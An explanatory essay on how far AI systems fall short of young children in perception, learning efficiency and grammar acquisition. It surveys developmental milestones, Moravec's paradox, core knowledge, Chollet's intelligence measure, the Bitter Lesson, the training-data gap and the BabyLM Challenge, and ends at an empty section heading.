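# How far AI falls short of a young child, and what that says about human-level AI

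## What a young child can do, and what it would mean for a machine to match it

Researchers were comparing thinking machines with young children before the field of artificial intelligence (AI) had a name. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, but researchers say that similar systems do worse than a three-year-old at seeing, handling objects, or learning from a small amount of experience.

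*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 388 picture questions that need little language or schooling, such as following one line through a tangle, finding the odd shape out, or working out how a solid object looks from another side. The best model tested in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly. Adults averaged 94.1%, and six-year-olds in a pilot study also beat the model. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on an exam of college-level questions from 30 disciplines.

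Early-childhood competence means what a typically developing child can do by about age five. Some researchers infer from gaps like the one between AI and a young child that human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, must be a long way off. To judge that inference, we need some agreement on what the child can do and what it would mean for a machine to match those abilities.

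### Abilities by age

Parents and doctors in the United States use milestone checklists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency. The checklists run from two months (*Your baby at 2 months*, 2025) to age five, and each item is something that at least 75% of children do by the stated age. According to *CDC's Revised Developmental Milestone Checklists*, a summary for family doctors, the experts behind the 2022 revision had published norms for most of the items.

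The checklists are meant to help adults notice delays, so they list what an adult can see at home. They include little about what infants expect of objects, and nothing about whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. Experiments fill part of this gap for the first year or so. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reviews studies in which infants look longer when an object floats in mid-air, when two objects seem to pass through each other, or when a person switches goals. Psychologists still dispute why the infants look longer.

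The papers also give different ages for when these abilities appear. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* gives around five months as the age when infants can keep a hidden object in mind. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, which used pupil size to measure surprise, found evidence of expectations about hidden objects at 18 months but not at 10. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* reports that seven-month-olds expect a person to keep reaching for the same object. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* cites several studies in which six-month-olds understood a few common words, though its own result was weaker.

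The behavior closest to early experimenting appears in a study by Stahl and Feigenson, described in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*. They showed 11-month-olds an object that seemed to do something impossible, such as going behind one screen and turning up behind another. These infants then explored the object more than infants who had seen an ordinary event, and they were more likely to learn something new about it.

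Where an ability belongs to an earlier or later age than its column, the entry gives the age.

| | About 6 months | About 18 months | 3 years | 5 years | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Keeps a hidden object in mind (disputed) | Expects a hidden object to be where it went | Pretends that a block is food for a doll (by 30 months) | Says what a coat or a crayon is for (by 4) | *Primary Cognitive Categories* at 6 months; *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* at 18 months; CDC at 3 and 5 years |
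| People | Expects a person to keep reaching for the same thing (7 months) | Points to show someone something interesting | Notices other children and joins their play | Takes turns and follows rules in games | *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* at 6 months; CDC after that |
| Language | Understands a few common words (evidence mixed) | Tries to say three or more words besides names for parents | Holds a conversation of at least two exchanges | Tells a story with at least two events | *Word knowledge in Norwegian infants* at 6 months; CDC after that |
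| Finding out causes | Explores things by mouth | Explores an object more after it behaves impossibly (11 months) | Asks questions, including "why" | Says what comes next in a well-known story (by 4) | *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* at 18 months; CDC at the other ages |
| Movement | Rolls over; reaches for a toy | Walks unaided; climbs on and off a couch | Threads large beads; uses a fork | Hops on one foot; does up some buttons | CDC |

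The row on causes is the weakest, because asking "why" shows that a child is curious but doesn't show how well the child can work out the answer. The table also mixes tasks that are hard for machines with tasks that are trivial for them. Any current language model can count to ten, say what a coat is for and tell a story with two events, but fastening buttons is hard for a machine.

### How language models and vision-language models learn

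A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers first split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The child kicked the", the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If *x*₁ to *x*ₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far and *x*ₜ is the next one, training lowers the average of the penalty −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), which is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime gives the network grammar, facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

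Developers then usually train the model further. They show it examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The scores can come from people or from a program that checks a proof or runs code. Training data is everything the network receives during training. After release, the model's numbers normally stay fixed. A user can tell the model something new, and it can use that within the conversation, but turning it into a lasting skill takes more training. Children don't have separate periods for learning and for using what they have learned.

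A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video as well as text. One part of the network converts small patches of a picture into lists of numbers, which the rest processes together with the words. Much of the training data pairs pictures with text, so a photograph of a ball makes the token "ball" more probable. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite found that models could reach 42.9% on the college-level exam mentioned above from the text alone, so a good score on a picture exam is weak evidence that a model sees well.

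### Performance, learning and method

"The machine falls short of a child" can mean that the machine fails at something the child does, that it succeeds only after more experience than any child receives, or that it succeeds in a different way from the child. People often confuse these claims, but the word "ball" illustrates how much they differ.

Whether a VLM matches a young child's performance depends on whether knowing the word "ball" means naming the object or fetching it when asked. A VLM can name the ball in a photograph and list a dozen games that use one. A child of 18 months can follow a simple spoken request, such as handing over a toy, and the CDC lists kicking a ball by age two and catching a large one most of the time by age four. The VLM does at least as well as the child at naming the ball, but a VLM with no body can't fetch it.

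A model's success at naming balls doesn't measure its data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The model has probably processed more captioned pictures of balls than a child will see balls. The child has had a few balls in a few rooms, and a handful of people who said the word while rolling or looking for one. To measure the model's data efficiency, researchers have to give it roughly the experience a child gets and see what it learns. It might learn to pick out balls in general, or only the ones it had already seen.

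A machine that learns the word "ball" from as much data as a child gets may have done so by linking the sound to a round shape because the two kept occurring together. Whether children learn that way is unsettled. *Meaning as mentalization* contrasts the classical view that children associate words with things and the view that they work out what the speaker intends. An experimenter could distinguish the two by having an adult look into a bucket and say a new word while the learner is looking at a different toy. A learner that relies on association would attach the word to the toy in view, while one that follows intentions would attach it to whatever is in the bucket. A machine could name every ball in a picture book and still get this wrong, and so could a child if the associative view is right.

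For an employer deciding whether to use a system, performance is nearly all that matters. A prediction that progress will stall when the supply of text runs out depends on how machines learn. Differences of method seem to matter in practice mainly when they predict failures in unfamiliar situations, so they are partly a question of performance.

### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that this would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, and that about sixty people working at his speed could write the program in fifty years. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

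Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the advantage that an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can try to fix it in the next machine. The teacher would use rewards and punishments, but these carry little information (roughly, no more than the number given), so the teacher would also need a language for giving instructions. Turing had taught one such machine a few things himself, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

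Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Current language models start nearly blank, as he hoped, but they train on far more data than a child receives before reaching similar skill. This difference is the data gap. One possible reason for it is that Turing was wrong to think a child's mind starts nearly blank. The core knowledge hypothesis holds that infants start with built-in systems for objects, agents, number and space.

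Turing was less worried about the machine lacking legs and eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other in some way. He was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to buy the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them, so he recommended trying both.

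### Moravec's paradox

Three decades later, machines were much better at abstract activities than at perception and movement. In *Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1984) recalled early programs that played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people within narrow domains. He also described the Stanford Cart, a robot that used a camera to steer around obstacles. It computed for about 15 minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he made the observation known as Moravec's paradox, that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult level but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

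Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In the 1984 paper he estimated that sensing and muscle control had developed over a billion years, common sense over perhaps a million, and deep abstract thought over only a few thousand, so he considered abstract thought "little more than a parlor trick", which people perform inefficiently. By his estimate, one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding machine, could do a thousand sums a second, so computers easily beat people at arithmetic. Vision uses a large part of the brain at close to full efficiency, so a computer needs raw power to match it. He judged the computers of the day 100,000 times too slow for this, though the steps he gives multiply out to about a million.

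The paradox predicts that machines will acquire the oldest and most effortless human skills last. It does not predict when, or imply that machines can never acquire them. Moravec thought these skills needed a great deal of computing power, and he expected computers to become powerful enough to reach human equivalence in about twenty years. The paradox also does not settle whether a machine that lacks a child's skills can reason well about the everyday world, which is the question that matters most for human-level AI.

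The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts even the predicted order. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither group interesting. If they leave both out, all the remaining tasks will be hard for people and easy for machines, or the reverse. The same objection applies to comparisons with children. A list of only the things that toddlers can do and machines cannot will be impressive, but it will leave out the things both can do, such as counting to ten.

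Narayanan also offers a counterexample in object recognition, an ancient skill that used to illustrate the paradox. Machines became much better at recognising objects in pictures around 2012 and 2013. Moravec's defenders can fairly reply that, by Narayanan's own account, this breakthrough had to wait for graphics processors, and Moravec had asked for more computing power. AI's progress in mathematics is also consistent with both views. Narayanan suspects that AI reasons well where it can get quick and accurate feedback, as in chess, and mathematics can provide this because software can check formal proofs. But Moravec, too, would have expected abstract reasoning to come early.

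### What "human-level AI" covers

How much a child's abilities matter to human-level AI depends on how the term is defined. Turing hoped for machines that would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", which leaves out most of the table's bottom row. Moravec measured human equivalence by the computing power of a whole brain, and he thought most of the brain's work was sensing and moving. Later definitions also differ on whether the machine has to match a typical adult or an expert, and on whether it has to do so on every task or on most. The term "superhuman AI", meaning AI that exceeds people, is ambiguous in the same ways.

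None of these versions requires a machine to acquire abilities in the order that children do. A system could meet the standard of doing most desk work while failing picture puzzles that six-year-olds solve. Failing even one such puzzle would disqualify it if the standard were every cognitive task, no matter how many theorems it had proved.

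## What children are thought to have that machines lack

A model that fails a puzzle a six-year-old can solve might only need more training, or it might lack something that every young child has. Among researchers who think something is missing, some point to knowledge that infants show within months of birth and others to the way children learn. They therefore give different advice on how to build a machine with a child's abilities.

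### Causal models of objects and people

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish learning by recognising patterns from learning by building models. Recognising patterns means finding the features that tend to go with a label or a reward. A learner that builds models works out what caused the things it sees, and can then explain them, imagine how they could have gone differently, and plan. They think people mostly build models, while the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

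"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as its main example. In this 1983 Atari game, the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, matched or beat people at 29 of 49 games. But after 924 hours of Frostbite, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer managed after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but the first was below 3.5% after two hours of play, when random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and scored about as well as the professional within 20 minutes, though they call this an informal experiment.

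Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to what people bring to the game. People have intuitive physics, a set of everyday expectations about objects, and intuitive psychology, which covers other people's goals and beliefs. A newcomer who sees an expert steer away from the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one. People also build new ideas out of familiar parts (compositionality), so they can treat a new level as another arrangement of floes, fish and birds. They look for causes, and soon notice that landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo. They have also learned from earlier games what to expect of games in general, which is an example of learning to learn.

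If this is right, a person who knows Frostbite should be able to switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, with hardly any practice. A network that has only learned which moves raise the score would have to train again.

Evidence also supports the separate ingredients. Lake had helped write a program that represents a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes, which it can recombine into new characters. After practice on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it recognised a new character from a single example as well as people did. The best neural networks with the same preparation made errors 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. In physics, Facebook's PhysNet network matched people at judging from photographs whether a small tower of blocks would fall, but it needed at least 100,000 training scenes to learn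 this one judgement.

The case for intuitive psychology relies more on argument than on evidence. A character who blocks another's path to a box seems to be hindering them, but if the box contains something harmful that the other character doesn't know about, the same act looks like protection. A learner that represents goals and beliefs can work out each new case, while one that has only linked blocking with badness needs a new rule for each variation.

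These comparisons are a decade old and mostly involve networks trained for one narrow kind of task. Lake and colleagues also wrote that neural networks were far from human language abilities, which is no longer a fair description. Current language models can take on a new goal from one sentence of instructions, although nobody programmed them with the concept of an object or a person. This is evidence against the view that such flexibility has to be designed in.

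Lake and colleagues are neutral on whether the ingredients are innate or learned, and claim only that human-like learning depends on having them. But they doubt that a network with a fixed design can learn them from scratch, however much data it gets. They would be wrong about this if a model clearly acquired intuitive physics and psychology through ordinary training. Even then, their point about efficiency would still hold if the model needed far more experience than a child.

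### Core knowledge

The core knowledge hypothesis, which comes largely from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, proposes that specific systems of knowledge are innate. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) describes four of these systems. One represents objects as holding together, continuing to exist and affecting each other only by contact. Another represents some objects as agents that pursue goals efficiently. The number system can compare, add and subtract small quantities, and the geometry system represents distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

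The best evidence is about objects. Lake and colleagues cite studies by Spelke and others in which two-month-old infants expected objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through each other. Two months is younger than the ages in the previous section, and the interpretation of such studies is open to the same dispute. Infants also seem to use these principles to divide a scene into objects before they use color or texture. At around six months they expect liquids, but not solids, to get through a barrier, and their understanding of support, containment and collisions changes several times before their first birthday. So even if the hypothesis is true, much of a one-year-old's intuitive physics develops after birth.

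An ability's early appearance is also weaker evidence that it is innate than it might seem, because a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours. Finding the expectations in newborns, before any relevant experience, would support the hypothesis more strongly. If the hypothesis is right, a learner without the built-in systems will need much more data than an infant to develop the same expectations. The best evidence against it would be a general-purpose learner that developed them from roughly what an infant sees.

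### Imitation and discovery

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist and philosopher at Berkeley, thinks children discover what is true by exploring, while AI models pass on what people already know. She calls AI a cultural technology (*Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025), and on this view a language model is more like a library than a person.

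In The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik explains what AI can't do through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes its maker's control. According to the Templeton Foundation, she told an audience that the golem is "not the correct story" about current systems, and offered the folk tale of stone soup instead. In it, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and villagers add the real ingredients. The villagers stand for the people whose writing went into a language model's training data.

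Children, by contrast, behave somewhat like scientists. Lake and colleagues cite experiments in which children looked for evidence that would decide between two explanations, and varied one thing at a time to find a cause. The 11-month-olds in the previous section who explored an object after it seemed to do something impossible are another example. A column by the president of the Association for Psychological Science contrasts the creative four-year-old with "the predictable AI". Training a model to predict text does favor probable continuations, but a child who is experimenting often has to try something improbable.

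If Gopnik is right, models will do well when people have already written down the answer or something close to it, and badly when the learner has to act to find out. For example, an unfamiliar toy might light up only when a particular two of its five buttons are held down together. A child can find the right pair by trying different combinations. A model that has read about similar toys may suggest sensible things to try, but it can't learn from its reading which two buttons work on this one.

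AI's progress in mathematics is a problem for the strictest version of the thesis. A proof of a theorem no one had proved can't be in the training data, so a system that produces one has done more than pass on what people knew. But checking a proof needs no contact with the physical world, whereas learning how the toy works requires pressing its buttons. The thesis is more plausible as a claim about learning causes through action. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik ask in their subtitle what children can do that models "cannot (yet)", so they allow that the difference could be temporary.

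### Predicting an abstract description

Yann LeCun thinks the problem begins with what models learn to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was at Meta, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. He proposes a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. He treats common sense as a world model that shows what is impossible, and he thinks machines could learn it mostly by watching.

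Predicting a video pixel by pixel is a wasteful way to learn this. If a ball rolls behind a box, the useful prediction is that it will come out on the other side. A model that has to generate every pixel of the next frame must also predict exactly how the light will flicker on the carpet, which is practically impossible and doesn't matter.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One reader's notes, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), give its main steps, which look like this for the rolling ball:

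1. Take two related inputs, *x* and *y*. Here *x* is the video before the ball goes behind the box, and *y* is the video after it comes out.
2. One network, an encoder, turns *x* into a list of numbers, *s*ₓ. Another encoder turns *y* into a second list, *s*ᵧ. These lists are the abstract descriptions.
3. A third network, the predictor, uses *s*ₓ to guess what *s*ᵧ will be.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the guess and the actual *s*ᵧ.

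Because the system never has to produce the video *y* itself, the encoders can leave out the carpet and keep the position of the ball. But if both encoders give the same list of numbers for every video, the guess is always perfect and the system has learned nothing. Training must therefore also ensure that the lists carry information about the videos.

LeCun proposes stacking these systems in levels. A low level predicts the next moment in some detail, and a higher level predicts further ahead in less detail. If the predictor also receives a possible action, the machine can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. It would choose according to built-in goals, which LeCun calls "intrinsic objectives" in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (quoted in Wollowski, 2024). Designers would also build in the overall structure, but the machine would learn about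 objects and people through training.

LeCun argues that a JEPA trained on video should learn that objects still exist when hidden, and learn it more efficiently than a model that predicts pixels. Meta has tested this idea with its V-JEPA video models. The proposal would look much weaker if models that predict pixels or words acquired the same common sense as efficiently. The argument that predicting every detail is wasteful is stronger for video than for text, because a language model can give every possible next token a probability, but there are far too many possible video frames for a video model to do the same.

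### Chollet's definition of intelligence

All of these proposals assume that children learn efficiently, but "efficiently" can mean several things. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the learner started with, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the test was. He doesn't measure intelligence by skill alone because developers can make a machine skilled at a known task by programming in the solution or supplying unlimited practice, and neither shows that the machine could learn something new.

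His measure defines the complexity of a solution as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well enough is 1,000 bits long. If a learner already has a routine for tracking moving objects, it might need only 800 more bits to specify that program. Its prior knowledge of the game then counts as 200 bits.

In simplified notation, the formula is:

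*Intelligence* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as success at the task, and *ω* is how much we value that success. If we are interested in human-like intelligence, tasks that mean nothing to people get a value of zero.
- *C* is a curriculum, which is one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only courses that end in success, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.
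- *GD* is generalization difficulty. It is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had the learner's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if that program, with the starting knowledge, is already enough to pass the test.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner's starting knowledge supplies.
- *E* is experience, which adds up the relevant information in each training step that is still new to the learner, as a share of the solution's length.

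Suppose two learners reach the same score in this game. Both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, so *P* is 0.2 for each. The remaining 800 bits are spread over ten lessons of 80 bits each. Assume *GD* is 0.5, both learners are certain to succeed, and *ω* and *θ* are both 1.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson the first time, so it receives 800 bits of new information and its *E* is 0.8. The slow learner absorbs only 8 bits per showing, so it needs to see each lesson ten times. The first showing contains 80 bits that are new to it, the second 72, and so on down to 8. That adds up to 440 bits per lesson and 4,400 bits for all ten lessons, so its *E* is 4.4.

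| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10 | 100 |
| Final score in the game | Same | Same |
| *P* + *E* | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 4.4 = 4.6 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 | 0.5 / 4.6 ≈ 0.11 |

By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is about 4.6 times as intelligent on this task. A third program that contained the full solution from the start would score the same in the game, but its *GD*, and therefore its intelligence, would be zero.

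No one can calculate these numbers for a child or a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, and the ARC-AGI puzzles, first presented in this paper, are his attempt at such a test. He also says a fair comparison needs the same range of tasks, a fixed level of skill and similar starting knowledge, and he thinks that starting knowledge should be core knowledge.

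A definition can be a poor match for what people mean by a word, even though it can't be refuted the way a theory can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A machine that needed a thousand times as much experience as a child to learn would do badly on Chollet's measure, but it might still be able to do everything an adult can.

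### The case for building in less

Chollet recommends that developers program core knowledge into their systems. The computer scientist Rich Sutton recommends nearly the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson*, published the same year (2019). He wants researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and to build in only general methods that can discover such things.

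Sutton argues from the history of AI. Many chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed features for neural networks that learn their own. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps at first but progress then levels off, while search and learning continue to improve as computation gets cheaper.

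Later research has found similar patterns. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilizing training did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

The success of language models also fits Sutton's argument, but his examples show which methods perform best when computation is plentiful, not which learn from the least experience. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from at least 100 million games, while Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee had played about 50,000. Go programs can generate as many games as they need by playing themselves. It is much harder to generate realistic practice at talking to a parent or getting dressed.

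Sutton also allows for some built-in structure. He accepts that vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that something learned in one corner of a picture is also useful in the others. So the two sides disagree about how much to build in and how specific it should be.

An assumption like this is called an inductive bias. The learner makes it before seeing the data, and it makes some things easier to learn than others. Learners can start with biases or acquire them. A child who has learned several names for objects could notice that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, and use this to guess what the next new word refers to. Lake and colleagues describe statistical models that learn this way, picking up particular concepts and a general rule about concepts at the same time.

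A simple innate bias could also help a child learn a more complex concept. Lake and colleagues cite work suggesting that a tendency to notice things that move other things could help a learner develop the idea of an agent. They warn that even this bias may need complicated processing, since the learner must first detect the objects and their motion. If such simple biases are enough, children may need much less built-in knowledge than the core knowledge hypothesis proposes.

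### Evolution as the child's pretraining

Some deep learning researchers think it is unfair to compare how much data machines and children need to learn. A language model starts with random numbers, whereas a newborn has a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. These researchers treat evolution as the child's pretraining, the long first phase of training that prepares a model for later tasks. Lake and colleagues agree that people start with a large advantage and say this was their point. They want to know what it consists of and how a machine could get it.

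The size of the genome limits what evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four types, so each letter carries at most two bits and the total is at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each takes up more than 250 times as much space. The usual estimate for an adult brain is around a hundred trillion connections, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 of them and can't list their strengths the way a file lists the numbers in a trained model.

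The genome can, however, carry instructions for growing a brain, and short instructions can produce elaborate structures. The instructions could specify reflexes, rules for how connections change with experience, and a tendency to pay attention to certain things. The core knowledge systems might also fit in the genome, since specifying that objects don't vanish takes much less information than specifying everything a child later learns about particular objects.

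The genome is also limited in what kinds of knowledge it can supply. Chollet points out that natural selection transfers information very slowly, and only about things that affect survival or reproduction and stay the same over long periods. Evolution could have prepared infants for solid objects, which have been around throughout the history of life, but not for crayons or the English word "ball". Much of what a language model learns in training is of this second kind, which a child also has to learn after birth.

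Evolution can also change the design of the brain, while training a neural network usually adjusts the numbers in a design that researchers have already chosen. Lake and colleagues note that network designs improve mostly because researchers change them. The researchers play the part of evolution, as in Turing's comparison, so evolution's counterpart includes decades of AI research as well as the model's training data.

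So evolution may explain why children learn so well, but it can't have given them most of what they know by age five. The reply also doesn't remove the data gap for developers who want to build a machine that learns like a child. They would still have to supply the child's starting point, by designing it or by finding training that produces it.

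## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

The data gap is easiest to measure in language, because researchers can count words. They can use home recordings to estimate how many words a child hears, and some developers publish how much text they train their models on.

### Counting the words

A child hears something like 100 million words by age 13, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the sum is:

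15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 100 million = 112,500

The gap is therefore about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 100,000. Some accounts put it at three or four orders of magnitude, which fits older models better. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from roughly 200 billion words, or 2,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard. Llama 2, released in 2023, learned from somewhat under 2 trillion, or up to 20,000 times as many.

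A five-year-old has heard many fewer words than a teenager, and the number also varies between homes. Rough estimates range from 100,000 words a month, where adults say little to the child, to a million. The table assumes a constant rate, which is not quite right because young infants sleep so much.

| Words heard per month | By age 5 | By age 13 | Llama 3's training text compared with the five-year-old's total |
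|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 million | 16 million | 1.9 million times as large |
| 640,000 | 38 million | 100 million | 290,000 times as large |
| 1 million | 60 million | 156 million | 190,000 times as large |

According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At the middle rate in the table, a person would need about 1.5 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on.

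These ratios overstate how much text a machine needs just to learn to talk, because Llama 3's training also taught it programming, history and much else that no five-year-old knows. Training a model on only as much language as a child hears gives a fairer comparison.

"Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why", an August 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, starts from the observation that until recently only a human child could learn a human language to fluency, and now AI can too. WorldPing's *Kids outlearn AI* repeats the observation. The magazine interviewed Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 30 million words, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still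 Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year to do better than that. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and the organisers test what it has learned. At the rate in the middle row of the table, a child hears 10 million words by around 16 months and 100 million by 13 years. The organisers hope to find cheaper ways to train models and to learn about children. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained on this much language are important for psycholinguistics, the study of how people learn and process language.

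The organisers supply a corpus, a collection of text for training. It contains transcripts of adults talking with young children, but also film subtitles, stories and simplified Wikipedia articles. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), 58% of the corpus's second version is transcribed speech, counting subtitles as speech. Half of that comes from conversations with children, and part of those conversations is the children's own speech.

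Entrants may also bring their own text. The 2024 winners trained on equal parts of the official corpus, a corpus of educational web pages and a third corpus, so only about a tenth of their training text was speech to children. One of the 2025 winners used no speech to children. Children hear some language that is richer than everyday talk, such as when a parent reads a book aloud, but nobody has established how much of it a realistic corpus should contain.

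### How BLiMP scores grammar

The main grammar test in the competition is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Each item consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, as in this example:

- The toys on the floor are broken.
- The toys on the floor is broken.

The model doesn't have to answer a question. Researchers compute how probable it finds each sentence, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the words:

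log *p*(sentence) = Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The two sentences are identical up to and including "floor", so that part contributes equally to both probabilities. Suppose the model then gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.03, and gives "broken" a probability of 0.01 after either verb. The first sentence is then twice as probable, a difference of about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and the model gets the pair right. A model that had learned only that "is" often follows a singular noun such as "floor" would have given the second sentence a higher probability. The score is the percentage of pairs the model gets right, so guessing scores about 50%.

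Because the sentences in a pair are so similar, the test partly controls for how common their words are and how plausible the situation is. This matters because, according to some critics Bazin and colleagues discuss, the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on what the sentence means. Other critics object that people can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version next to it, so a model can pass the test with less ability than a person has. A model also gets full marks even if it prefers the correct sentence only very slightly.

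### Results from 2023 to 2026

The winners have mostly succeeded by changing the network or the training task. In 2023, the best entry was a version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The new version let each layer of the network draw on all the layers before it. According to *BabyLLM Challenge Findings*, the winner did better on three of four evaluations than the largest Llama 2 model, which had trained on thousands of times as much text. But the evaluations measured little of what Llama 2 had learned, since it can hold a conversation and the winner can't.

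The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The 2025 winners in both tracks kept this design but hid words more selectively, so the model spent less of its training on words it could already predict. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for models that learn from English, Dutch and Chinese.

Bazin and colleagues compared nine papers from 2021 to 2026, including the competition's winners, and found that models trained on child-like text generally did worse than people on the grammar tests. They also question whether gap-filling models like BERT are a good comparison with children, since children learn to produce sentences and these models don't.

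The competition has given little support to two plausible ideas about why children learn so well. The first is that adults help by talking to children in a special way. Replacing ordinary text with speech to children has had mixed effects on models, and *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) cites an earlier study suggesting that a corpus made up only of such speech may teach a model less than the BabyLM mixture. The second idea is that children benefit from hearing simple sentences before complex ones. Entrants have tried sorting the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, without consistent gains. Choosing what the model practises next based on its own progress has worked better, though this may not resemble anything that happens in a child.

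The limit on words is also less strict than it looks, because a model can train on the same text many times. The first two rounds did not limit the number of passes. Since 2025 the limit has been ten, which still allows a billion words of training from a 100-million-word text. The organisers argued that people can also return in memory to what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a large assumption about how children learn grammar, and that the organisers gave no evidence for it.

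### Training on the words of individual families

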